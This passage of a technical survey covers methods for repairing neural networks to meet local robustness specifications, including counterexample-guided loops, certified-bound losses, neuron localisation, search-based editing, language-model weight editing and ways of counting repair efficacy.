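The remedy is to run a verifier after each edit, add any counterexample it finds to the list, and train again. In the toy network, the verifier returns the counterexample (0.4, 0.6). Training on both counterexamples lowers the second weight to 0.4 as well, which gives the repair that linear bounds proved earlier.

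Goldberger and colleagues used a solver for the editing step in this loop. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use gradient descent on all the weights. Their loss is

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ max(0, −cᵢ(θ)),

where J is the network's original training loss and cᵢ is negative when the network violates the specification at counterexample i. For local robustness, −cᵢ is the amount by which the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one. The constants μᵢ multiply violations here, not weight changes. Each starts at 1, and SpecRepair doubles it whenever a round of training leaves that counterexample uncorrected. The penalties therefore grow only as far as the stubborn cases require, and J protects accuracy on the whole training set. If the training data are unavailable, SpecRepair samples inputs and uses the original network's outputs as targets.

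SpecRepair also saves time on verification by first searching for counterexamples with a global optimisation routine, which is fast but may miss some. It calls a verifier, ERAN, only if this search finds none. ERAN may then prove the specification or return another counterexample for the next round.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the tool on a digit classifier with a clean accuracy of 97.8%, at ε = 0.03. When repairing one ball at a time, it succeeded in all 100 cases, and the median accuracy afterwards was 96.0%. It also repaired all ten groups of ten balls, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 balls at once, it repaired three of the four groups.

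On a CIFAR-10 network, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 balls. Of the other attempts, six ran out of time, five failed and one ended with an "unknown" from the verifier. Clean accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%, presumably because the repair resumed training on the full training set. A fair test would give the unrepaired network the same extra training. DL2, which doesn't use a verifier to decide when to stop, repaired all 100 balls, but with a lower accuracy of 61.8%. DL2 repaired only ten of 100 balls on the digit classifier.

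An edit can depend heavily on which counterexamples the search finds. On the aircraft networks, SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 cases, and the repaired networks typically chose the same advice as the originals on 99.5% of sampled inputs, but one did so on only 14.5%. In a later study with an improved version of the tool, that network again matched its original on 14.5% of sampled inputs when the counterexamples came from SpecRepair's own search, but on 99.5% when they came from a verifier.

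### Whether the loop ends

In that later study, *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) also ask whether the loop must end. They treat repair as an optimisation problem with one constraint for every point of the ball. Each round solves the problem with only finitely many of those constraints, and the verifier picks the next one to add.

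The loop provably ends for some simple models. If the margin is a linear function of the input, its lowest value over a box occurs at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, and every edit must keep the corners already found correct, so the verifier eventually has no new corner to return. The same argument covers a single ReLU neuron. It gives no useful limit on running time for whole images, because their boxes have too many corners.

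In a network with hidden layers, the worst point can lie anywhere in the ball and move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues constructed a network for which the loop may run forever, but their example needs an unbounded set of inputs. For bounded sets, which include every ε-ball, they could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends.

These results assume that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. Most verifiers stop at the first one they find, and then the loop can run forever, even on a trivial model. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, the specification requires the output to be at least zero for every x between 0 and 1, and each edit picks the smallest θ that corrects the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst point, x = 1, the first edit gives the correct answer, θ = 1. But a verifier might instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10,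 and so on towards 1/2. These are all genuine counterexamples, but each edit raises θ only as far as the latest one, so θ approaches 1/2 and never passes it.

Requiring a margin solves the problem in this example. If every edit must leave each listed point with an output of at least 0.1, then θ rises by more than 0.1 per round, and the loop ends within ten rounds. The same argument applies to networks. A new counterexample has a margin of at most zero, while the earlier ones have margins of at least γ. If the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the new point lies at least γ/L away from every earlier one. A ball can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end.

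This requires limits on the weights, so that one value of L holds throughout, and edits that always achieve the margin on the whole list. Neither is guaranteed, and even if both hold, the number of points could be extremely large in 784 dimensions. The question remains open for the loop without a margin or weight limits.

Endless loops do not seem to be the main problem in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired a small convolutional digit classifier on 50 groups of 25 balls with radius 0.03. Each edit used a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the original training rate, and ran for a tenth of a pass through the data. All 50 repairs succeeded within three hours when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, and median accuracy stayed at about 97.5%. When the verifier searched for the worst counterexample instead, 48 succeeded. Across their experiments, failures came from time limits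 or from edits that could not correct the listed points, and no run took unusually many rounds.

Boetius and colleagues report that using the worst counterexamples led to fewer rounds in 56% of the digit repairs and more in 20%, but finding them took so long that the whole repair was usually slower. It was usually fastest to run a gradient-based attack until it found no more counterexamples, and only then call the verifier. This was fastest in 70% of the digit repairs, while using the verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

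### Lowering a guaranteed bound

Gradient descent can also optimize the verifier's bounds directly, without counterexamples. For each wrong class i, bound propagation gives a lower bound mᵢ on the correct logit's lead over that class throughout the ball. Using these bounds in place of the actual leads in the cross-entropy gives the loss log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)). Interval bounds are computed with sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, so standard automatic differentiation software can compute the gradient.

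As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* explains, this loss is never lower than the true worst loss in the ball. A low enough value therefore proves that the network is robust throughout the ball. The loss at a counterexample found by an attack is never higher than the true worst loss, so lowering it may leave the worst case unchanged.

For non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ into B, the interval bound on the toy network's margin is 0.1 − 0.2w₁ − 0.2w₂. Gradient ascent on this bound lowers both weights from the start, whereas training on (0.6, 0.4) changed only one. The bound is positive only if w₁ + w₂ < 0.5. If the repair must also keep the label B at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each weight has to exceed 0.25. No pair of weights then satisfies all three conditions, even though setting both to 0.4 is a correct repair.

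Tighter bounds would solve this case, but they do not always make a better loss. In training from scratch, losses built on linear bounds have consistently performed worse than losses built on intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports two explanations: tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and interval training shapes the network so that its interval bounds become tight. A repair that freezes most layers can reshape the network only a little, so the finding may not carry over to repair.

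Training on guaranteed bounds alone also tends to lower clean accuracy. The best recent methods therefore combine the loss on attacked inputs, weighted by 1 − α, with the interval-bound loss, weighted by α. This combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove robustness and a verifier must still check the trained network. SABR and STAPS are both methods of this kind, and they lost far more clean accuracy than PREPARED in Tao and Thakur's repair experiments.

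### Training only the influential weights

Another way to limit damage is to train fewer weights. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) repairs a network on a finite list of misclassified inputs without access to the training set. Its tool, I-REPAIR, identifies the weights most closely tied to the errors and fine-tunes those. According to Ma and colleagues, it needs some clean inputs as well as the misclassified ones and gives no guarantee for a region.

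A gradient measures a weight's influence on a failing input by how much the margin there changes when the weight changes slightly. An ideal weight to edit has a large influence on the failures and a small one on the clean inputs. In the toy network, raising the weight on h₁ by one unit lowers the margin at the counterexample (0.6, 0.4) by 0.2 and raises the margin at the clean input (0.7, 0.3) by 0.4. The only weight that can correct the error therefore has twice the influence on the clean input. The loss still needs its clean term because choosing which weights to edit cannot remove this conflict.

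The weight on h₂ has no influence at (0.6, 0.4), so a selection based on that counterexample would freeze it. The network cannot become robust on the ball until that weight also changes, unless the repair edits the hidden layer or a bias. Inside a verification loop, a method that selects weights this way must therefore reselect them whenever the verifier adds a counterexample.

### Moving features instead of decision boundaries

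ProRepair (Ma et al., 2025) uses the split described at the start, training the early layers that extract features and leaving the classifying layers unchanged. The classifying part contains one activation layer in small networks and two in larger ones. For each counterexample, ProRepair looks for a small box of features that the classifying layers already label correctly, then trains the extractor to move the counterexample's features towards that box.

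The search for the box starts at the counterexample's current features and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a box of radius r around the current centre. Ma and colleagues use r = 0.1 in most experiments.
2. Run bound propagation through the classifying layers. For each wrong class, this gives a linear function of the features that never exceeds the correct logit's lead.
3. If every lead is provably non-negative throughout the box, return its centre.
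4. Otherwise add up the linear functions for the unproved classes and move the centre to the corner where the sum is highest. The sign of each coefficient shows which end of the range to choose, so this step needs no solver.
5. Repeat, and report failure if a fixed number of moves does not produce a safe box.

The two-class example from the last-layer program, where the margin is h₁ − h₂, illustrates the search. Suppose a counterexample has the features (1.0, 1.2), which is one corner of the feature box and has a margin of −0.2. A box of radius 0.1 around this point has a worst margin of −0.4. The search moves to the best corner of this new box, (1.1, 1.1), and the box around that point has a worst margin of −0.2. The next move is to (1.2, 1.0), where the worst margin is zero, and the search stops.

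ProRepair then trains the extractor to reduce the average Euclidean distance between the counterexamples' features and the centres of their boxes. It stops as soon as the network labels every listed input correctly. In the example, features of (1.15, 1.05) would be enough, with a margin of 0.1.

Ma and colleagues prove that if an input's features lie within Euclidean distance r of its box's centre, the network satisfies the requirement at that input. No single feature can then differ from the centre by more than r, so the features lie inside the box, where bound propagation has already established the label. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 100 features and r = 0.1, a corner of the box lies at distance 1 from the centre and so fails the condition, although bound propagation has established the label there too.

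The training target is the centre of the box rather than its nearest point, because the distance to the box falls to zero at its surface. Ma and colleagues found that the gradient of this distance also fades, so training can stall just outside the box.

They also compared the box with a simpler target, a single correctly labelled feature vector found by gradient descent. Accuracy was similar, but the box generalised better to other inputs of the same kind. One likely reason is that correctly labelled points surround the box's centre, whereas a single vector may lie right next to a decision boundary. Very small boxes generalised less well, and at r = 2.0 the looser bounds began to worsen the results.

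ProRepair edits early layers because changing the late ones alters which features receive which label. Training the feature extractor instead leaves those decision boundaries in place, so the target boxes stay valid throughout.

The argument has a gap, though, because editing the extractor also moves the features of clean inputs, and ProRepair's loss contains no clean inputs to limit that movement. Whether clean inputs keep their predicted classes depends on the edit being small and on their features lying far enough from a boundary. Editing the extractor also adds computation, since the verifier has to start again from the first edited layer after every edit.

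### From counterexamples to a proved region

The theorem about distance r covers only the listed inputs. To repair whole balls, ProRepair runs the procedure in a loop. It computes linear lower bounds on the margins over each ball. For the classes it cannot prove, it finds the corner of the ball where the sum of these bounds is lowest and runs the network there. If the network gives a wrong label, ProRepair adds the corner to its list of counterexamples. It corrects the counterexamples by moving features, then computes the bounds again.

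If some balls remain unproved, ProRepair cuts each of them in half. For each coordinate, it multiplies the width of the range by the total size of the coordinate's coefficients in the unproved bounds, then splits the ball along the coordinate with the highest product. This rule led to a proof on all 36 aircraft networks tested, with an average of 150 splitting steps. Splitting the widest range instead repaired 34 of them and took 358 steps on average.

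Splitting tightens the bounds and also helps find counterexamples. In the original toy network, the slopes of the two linear bounds cancel, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1 everywhere in the ball and doesn't show which corner to try. If ProRepair tried (0.4, 0.4), which the network labels correctly, its list of counterexamples would stay empty. After a split at x₁ = 0.5, the bound is lowest at (0.4, 0.6) in one half and at (0.6, 0.4) in the other, and both points are real counterexamples.

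ProRepair returns a network only when every bound on every piece is non-negative. Since the pieces cover the original balls and each bound holds for every input in its piece, the returned network meets the whole specification, apart from possible ties where a bound is exactly zero. Ma and colleagues prove this as their second theorem. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so any other way of choosing the weights would have it too if it ended with the same check. Unlike SpecRepair, ProRepair draws up a new list of counterexamples in each round, so an edit may undo an earlier correction, but the final check would detect this.

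The loop can fail because the search finds no safe box, training does not correct the whole list within its limit, or the number of pieces exceeds the budget of 10,000. If every piece of a single ball were split in every round, the ball would exceed that budget after 14 rounds, with 16,384 pieces. Splitting can therefore help a great deal when a few coordinates dominate the bounds, but much less when hundreds of pixels matter about equally.

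A repair attempt may fail even when a repair exists, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Ma and colleagues tested how the choice of bounds affects success on CIFAR-10 by running the same repair with three kinds of bound propagation. With 20 free input values, the repair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts using intervals and in all 50 using either kind of linear bound. With 160 free values, it succeeded in 41 attempts with the tightest bounds, 34 with a looser linear method and none with intervals. On the aircraft networks, where the regions are large, even the tightest of these bounds left some cases unproved. ProRepair also called a complete verifier for these networks, first when there were 100 pieces and again each time that number doubled.

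## Searching for a few weights to change

Search methods propose new weights, run the edited network and keep the changes that score best. The score can be anything a program can compute, including the number of inputs labelled correctly. Gradient descent cannot use that number directly, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves every label the same. But searching takes many trials, and the number of trials grows quickly with the number of weights that may change.

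Most search methods therefore work in two stages. The first, called fault localisation after the equivalent step in debugging software, ranks weights or neurons by how responsible they seem for the failures. The second tries new values for the highest-ranked ones. The first stage is needed because there are too many combinations of weights to try them all. Wurm's formal repair problem, for example, allows at most k weights to change. If k is five, there are nearly nine trillion ways to choose five of the 1,010 weights and biases in the last layer of the MNIST network described earlier.

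### Finding the suspect weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a tool that gives each last-layer weight two scores. The gradient loss measures how much the loss on the failing inputs changes when the weight changes slightly. The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the feature it acts on, which is its current contribution to the logit. Arachne keeps the scores separate because a weight with a large contribution may not be the cause of the error. It takes the weights with the highest gradient loss and selects those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other weight scores higher on both measures.

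For example, suppose four weights have gradient losses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and forward impacts of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Arachne selects the first, second and fourth. It drops the third because the second has higher values for both.

Neither score uses clean inputs, and both depend on which failures the user supplies. Arachne can therefore miss a weight that matters only at other counterexamples, as can the gradient-based selection described earlier.

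*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) objects that gradients capture correlation, whereas a repair needs to find the neurons that cause the failure. Its tool, CARE, fixes one hidden neuron's output x at a value β, runs the network on sampled inputs, and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour, written E[y | do(x = β)]. CARE repeats this for every hidden neuron and selects the top 10%.

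Sun and colleagues define y for unfairness, backdoors and safety violations. For local robustness, a natural choice would be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. In the toy network, this difference averages 0.1 over the counterexamples (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Fixing h₁ at zero corrects the first but not the second, which lowers the average to zero. Fixing h₂ at zero also lowers the average to zero, so CARE would flag both neurons.

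Intervening on one neuron at a time can miss neurons that duplicate each other. If either of two neurons is enough to cause an error, silencing one changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by averaging a neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. In this example, the neuron switched on first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

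SHARPEN, the tool presented in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, ranks layers and neurons this way. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one and needs only a single backward pass. It compares the values in a faulty network with those in a clean one. The score of layer l, which has M units, is

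C(l) = (1/M) Σₖ |S_faulty(k) − S_clean(k)|,

where S(k) is the approximate Shapley value of unit k. SHARPEN takes the layers with the highest scores and, within them, the neurons or convolutional filters with the largest differences.

This comparison suits backdoors because a copy of the network from before the attack may exist, whereas a classifier that is merely fragile has no clean copy. For adversarial repair, according to the paper, adversarial examples replace the inputs with a backdoor trigger. Presumably SHARPEN then compares the same network's behaviour on adversarial and ordinary inputs.

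Localisation can take most of the running time. In the paper's backdoor tests on VGG16, a large image classifier, SHARPEN took 12 seconds to locate its neurons, while CARE took 34,324 seconds (about nine and a half hours). CARE then reduced the backdoors' success by less than 2%. In Sun and colleagues' tests on shallower networks, CARE had cut backdoor success from over 98% to below 1%.

All these scores depend on a list of inputs. In *VeRe*, Ma and Yang instead use formal verification to localise the fault. The bounds it computes cover the whole region, so they can identify a neuron as a possible fault even if no known counterexample activates it. In the toy network, the bounds on h₁ and h₂ identify both weights leading into B as possible faults, even if the only known counterexample is (0.6, 0.4).

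VeRe repaired all 36 of its safety tasks, with an average generalisation of 99.87%. If generalisation means the share of held-out violations that the repair corrects, an average below 100% implies that at least one edited network still broke its safety property. Although VeRe uses verification to choose which neurons to edit, the edited network still needs to be verified.

### Trying new values

CARE and the 2019 version of Arachne both use particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one candidate set of values for the selected weights. It has a position x and a velocity v, and the program records the best position p that the particle has reached and the best position g that any particle has reached. In CARE, each round applies the updates

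v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x) and x ← x + v,

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. Suppose a weight is at 1 with velocity −0.1, its particle's best value is 0.8, and the swarm's best is 0.4. If r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.3, the new velocity is −0.08 − 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.30, and the weight moves to 0.7.

CARE runs 20 particles for up to 100 rounds to minimise (1 − α)UB + α(1 − accuracy), where UB is the measured rate of unwanted behaviour. The result can depend heavily on α. On a network that predicts whether bank customers will take up an offer, the remaining difference between age groups was 0.1 percentage points at α = 0.1 and 3.7 points at α = 0.9.

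The particles' starting positions also matter. Sun and colleagues report starting every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. Every difference in the update rule would then be zero and the swarm would never move, so their software presumably adds random variation. Arachne draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the layer's weights. This makes the particles differ but discards the trained values of the selected weights, which is a good reason to select only a few.

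Arachne maximises the fitness function

(N_patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1).

N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and L_neg is the loss on the failing inputs. N_intact is the number of inputs that were correct before the edit and remain correct, and L_pos is the loss on the inputs that were correct before the edit. Including the losses gives a candidate credit for progress even before a predicted label changes.

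The balance between the two terms depends on the sizes of the sets. Suppose there is one failing input and 200 correct ones, and each L is an average. Correcting the failure might lower its loss from 1.5 to 0.3, which raises the first term from 0.40 to 1.54. But if the average loss on the other 200 inputs rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the second term falls by 1.8, and the search rejects the repair even though all 200 are still classified correctly. Averaging the scores within each set and weighting the two averages explicitly would avoid this problem.

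Arachne searches by differential evolution, which replaced the particle swarm of its 2019 version, according to *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Like particle swarm, differential evolution maintains a population of candidates. In its basic form, it picks three of them, a, b and c, and computes a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed constant. It copies some entries of the result into a fourth candidate and keeps the new version only if its fitness is higher. For example, if F = 0.5 and one weight is 0.6 in a, 0.4 in b and 1.0 in c, the proposed value is 0.6 + 0.5(0.4 − 1.0) = 0.3. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike.

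Sohn and colleagues report that the particle-swarm version reduced the most frequent type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. In Ishimoto and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, their own tool repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors and Arachne repaired 17.1%. The errors in both studies were ordinary misclassifications.

SHARPEN uses CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each round it draws candidate weight changes δ from a normal distribution, scores them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also updates the covariance matrix, which describes how the changes to different weights vary together. If lowering two weights together helps but lowering either one alone does harm, the distribution gradually stretches in the direction that lowers both. The score to be minimised is

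D(δ) = w₁·V(δ)/V(0) + w₂·A(δ) + w₃·H(δ)/H(0) + w₄‖δ‖²,

where V is the violation measure, such as an attack's success rate, and A is the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. H is the squared distance between the edited network's activations on failing inputs and the original network's activations on clean ones. The user chooses the four constants w₁ to w₄.

The choice of optimiser seems to matter less than the choice of neurons. In the fairness tests, replacing CMA-ES with another derivative-free optimiser changed the reduction in unfairness from 78% to 87% and the drop in accuracy from 1.8% to 3.0%. On the adversarial task, editing the top-ranked neurons cut the attack's success rate by 95%, whereas editing randomly chosen or bottom-ranked ones cut it by less than 1%.

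### SHARPEN's tests on adversarial inputs

The adversarial experiments used two networks, a VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 trained on German traffic signs. The researchers created adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, using ε = 0.01 and 0.05. They chose one target label per dataset, "airplane" for CIFAR-10 and the 20 km/h speed limit for the traffic signs. They divided the successful examples into a repair set and a test set.

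The table gives the relative changes for SHARPEN and four of the six methods it was compared with. I-REPAIR is Henriksen and colleagues' gradient method, and PIAT is a form of adversarial training.

| Method | VGG13: attack success | VGG13: clean accuracy | ResNet18: attack success | ResNet18: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | −95.0% | −0.7% | −99.8% | −0.4% |
| CARE | −90.1% | −2.1% | −96.2% | −2.0% |
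| I-REPAIR | −99.9% | −14.4% | −86.2% | −7.9% |
| APRNN | −68.6% | −0.6% | −96.7% | −34.0% |
| PIAT | −82.4% | 0.0% | −73.5% | −3.2% |

Before repair, the attack's success rate was 80% on VGG13 and 70% on ResNet18, so SHARPEN's figures imply that it fell to about 4% and 0.1%. The paper does not explain why the rate starts below 100% on a set of successful examples. It also combines the results for the two values of ε, although the larger one is a much harder test.

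SHARPEN has the best balance of the two measures on both networks, but the success rate is a weak measure of robustness because it counts only the examples that receive the target label. If the target label is "airplane" and the edited network labels an altered picture of a cat "ship", the attack no longer counts as successful, although the label is still wrong.

A network that never gave the target label would have a success rate of zero. On CIFAR-10, it would also misclassify the tenth of the test images that belong to that class. SHARPEN lost far less accuracy than that, so its edit must have been more selective. The results on the traffic-sign network are harder to interpret because the data have 43 classes, and never giving one label would lower accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average, or less if the sign is rare.

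The test examples were also successful attacks on the original network, and the paper reports no new attack on the repaired one. Chi and colleagues' results for PRDNN and APRNN showed that a network can handle old adversarial inputs well and still have a new counterexample in every ball. SHARPEN's experiments therefore show that a small, well-chosen edit can neutralise a particular set of adversarial inputs on networks of realistic size, but they don't show that any ε-ball became robust.

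### Changing neurons instead of weights

Some methods change the outputs of selected neurons instead of the weights. One of them, DeepProv, by Ben Hmida and colleagues, records which neurons are active for each input and how values flow between them. It represents each run as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. A second neural network learns to distinguish the graphs of ordinary inputs from those of adversarial ones, and DeepProv identifies the nodes and edges that contribute most to the distinction. It then tests how modifying or deactivating them affects both kinds of input.

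In some cases, deactivating a single neuron improved robustness by 20%. Permanently deactivating a neuron is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so a verifier can check the result like any other weight edit. Like other weight edits, it can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

DeepProv selects nodes using adversarial inputs, so its choice may depend on the attack that produced them. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested it with several attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without, and describe it as independent of the attack. The average gain of about 55% is not enough to establish that independence. Testing whether the selection transfers between attacks requires selecting the nodes using one attack and measuring accuracy under another.

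In a related approach, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, 2025) search for short programs that modify a few neurons, then build these programs into the trained network to defend against adversarial examples.

### Edits proposed by a language model

Since November 2026, several groups have used general-purpose language models to edit neural networks, a practice known as weight-space programming. The language model performs both stages of the search, identifying the weights at fault and proposing new values for them. The proposed changes need testing like any other candidate repair.

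Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist's attention. They trained 18 networks, each with 433 weights and biases and one planted flaw. Twelve ignored a safety rule, three applied a shifted dose threshold, and three had a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5 received the clinical protocol and the weights but no data and no way to run code, so it had to propose an edit without testing any candidates.

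The model found 16 of the 18 flaws, and its edits removed all 16. The median edit changed three parameters, and the largest changed 53. Fourteen of the edits broke none of the correct decisions on about 420,000 test requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18. Random changes of the same number and size left an average error of 51% in the affected regions.

Wrong diagnoses led to harmful edits. On one network with a hidden trigger, the model identified the wrong rule, and its one-parameter edit broke 1,181 correct decisions. It also reported a flaw in one of the five healthy networks it examined, and the resulting edit broke 2,018 correct decisions. In both cases, the model had run out of time and the researchers had required an answer.

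Some successful edits also depended on very large weights, up to 20 million. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic. The usual half-precision format cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so in most of these cases the output overflowed and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. Limiting the size of each weight would rule out such edits, and such a limit is easy to add to a solver or a search.

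Fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol repaired all 18 networks in every run, including those with hidden triggers. A run took about three seconds and made a median of three correct decisions wrong. But fine-tuning changed nearly every parameter, whereas a person can read and check an edit to three parameters. The language model's advantage in this study was therefore the small size of its edits rather than its success rate.

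Fine-tuning does less well when labelled data are scarce. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that compute weight edits for image classifiers. For each type of corruption, it received 64 labelled corrupted images, 64 clean ones and eight chances to test a candidate. On ImageNet images with added noise or reduced contrast, the gain in accuracy plus any change in accuracy on clean images came to between 8.8 and 17.6 percentage points. The programs did better than all eight fine-tuning methods given the same images and number of tests.

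A fixed script is another useful baseline. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults that can arise when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as a weight array stored in the wrong order. A language-model agent repaired 33 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models. A script that the researchers wrote afterwards, knowing the fault types, repaired 30. On five fault types that the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. A correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 runs, and a wrong diagnosis led to one in none of 13, so here too finding the fault mattered more than choosing the new values.

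Results for other models and tasks are less favourable. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) reports that fixed procedures were faster and more reliable than language models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, even when the models had the same tools. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, finds that language models still lack the precision to patch a network without serious side effects.

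Language models often make edits much like those from existing formulas. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 mostly made rank-one changes to the last layer. It typically took the difference between the average features of the images to be corrected and those of other images, then added a multiple of this difference to the weights of the desired class and subtracted it from those of the wrong class. Like the rank-one formula described earlier, this method uses only the features of the supplied images and ignores the rest of a ball.

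None of these experiments tests the repair of ε-balls, and no published study seems to. *Spec2Weights* (2026) is about certifying networks that a language model writes from a specification, which is a different task. The clinical results may not carry over, because every ignored rule and shifted threshold that the model found was visible in individual neurons. A robustness failure often comes from small changes to hundreds of pixels that add up across many neurons, and it may not be visible in any single neuron.

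### Adding a verifier to the search

A search that scores candidates on a finite list of inputs could accept the toy network's one-point fix, so it guarantees nothing about the rest of the region. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) contrasts Arachne, which has no formal guarantee, with Goldberger and colleagues' method, which has one because it uses a verifier. CARE's definition of success is also too lenient for local robustness, because it accepts a network whose violation rate is below a chosen threshold, whereas a single counterexample makes a ball fail.

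One way to obtain a guarantee is to include the verifier's lower bound on the margin in the score. The search needs no gradients, so any verifier that returns a bound will work. But 20 particles and 100 rounds produce 2,000 candidates. If the repair set has 50 balls and each takes one second to verify, the search takes about 28 hours. It is usually faster to score candidates on known counterexamples and verify only the best one, in a loop like SpecRepair's.

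As with ProRepair, only the final check provides a guarantee. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) relies on such a check for control policies whose weights a language model wrote. These policies are still ordinary neural networks, so existing verification tools can check them against formal requirements.

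## Checking that the repaired network meets the specification

After a method returns new weights, an evaluator has to check how many of the listed balls are now robust. The number they report depends on how they count the balls, how hard they search for counterexamples and what their verifier can prove.

### Efficacy and its denominator

Efficacy is the share of the repair set's specifications that the edited network meets. Ma and colleagues call it the property satisfaction rate and define it as

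|{φ ∈ P : f̃ ⊨ φ}| / |P|,

where P is the repair set, f̃ is the edited network, and f̃ ⊨ φ means that the network meets specification φ at every input φ covers.

The denominator should be the number of specifications listed before the repair began. Some tools cut a ball into pieces while they work, but each ball must still count once. If a tool cuts a ball into 100 pieces and proves only 99, the ball still fails.

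Average efficacy should include failed runs. A linear program returns either a network that meets every requirement or nothing, so its efficacy looks perfect if the average covers only the networks it returned. A failed run leaves the user with the original network, which usually meets none of the listed specifications. A success rate such as "49 of 50 attempts" counts runs, so it should appear separately from efficacy.

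Provable repair methods still need to be checked by counting how many of the listed inputs the repaired network gets right. Ma and colleagues expect every provable method to reach 100%, but PRDNN reached 98% in one of their backdoor tests, getting one of the 50 listed inputs wrong.

### Stored counterexamples, fresh attacks and proofs

To support a claim that a repair succeeded, researchers may show that the edited network labels the stored counterexamples correctly, that a new attack finds no counterexample, or that a verifier proves the network robust throughout the ball. Only the proof rules out counterexamples everywhere in the ball.

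A robust ball passes any test on stored points and survives every attack, but a ball that isn't robust may pass too. A sound verifier errs only in the other direction, by failing to prove some robust balls. Therefore

share proved ≤ efficacy ≤ share that survives the attack,

and Maleki and Adibi use the same inequality to bracket a network's robust accuracy. The share of balls whose stored counterexamples are all corrected is also an upper limit, and usually a very loose one, since the method worked on exactly those points.

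The attack has to run on the edited network. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and the edit changes that gradient, so points found by attacking the original network are weak evidence about the edited one. Chi and colleagues attacked the edited networks and found new counterexamples in nearly every ball that PRDNN and APRNN had repaired. The attack should also retry the stored counterexamples, because a new search may not find them again.

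Even a fresh attack can miss many counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026, contains 60 specifications, some with counterexamples hidden from projected gradient descent, the standard attack. This attack repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the loss and clips it back into the permitted region. Ladner and colleagues report that αβ-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of the 60 specifications. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that runs projected gradient descent and then tries simple bounds, found none, so a check that relied on that attack alone would have passed all 60.

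The benchmark problems were designed to defeat the attack, so the gap should be smaller on an ordinary network. But training on the output of one attack during repair makes the network resist that attack in particular, so it is safer to test the repaired network with a different attack.

### Undecided specifications

Suppose the repair set has 100 specifications. After the edit, a verifier proves 62, an attack refutes 20, and 18 remain undecided. The certified efficacy, meaning the share proved, is 62%. The true efficacy is between 62%, if none of the undecided specifications holds, and 80%, if all of them do, so the reported result should be this range. Proving an undecided specification raises the lower end by one point, and finding a counterexample to it lowers the upper end by one point.

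Dropping the undecided cases gives 62/82, or 76%. This is a fair estimate for all the balls only if undecided balls are robust as often as decided ones, and there is no reason to expect that. Undecided balls are often those whose smallest margin is close to zero, whether positive or negative.

Dropping the undecided balls also gives a less thorough check a higher score. If nobody had run the attack and the verifier had also left the 20 refuted balls undecided, the same calculation would give 62/62, or 100%, for the same network.

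Counting the undecided balls as refuted would be equally wrong. More splitting might have settled them, for instance into the cases where one neuron is on and where it is off, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

### Networks that are easy to bound

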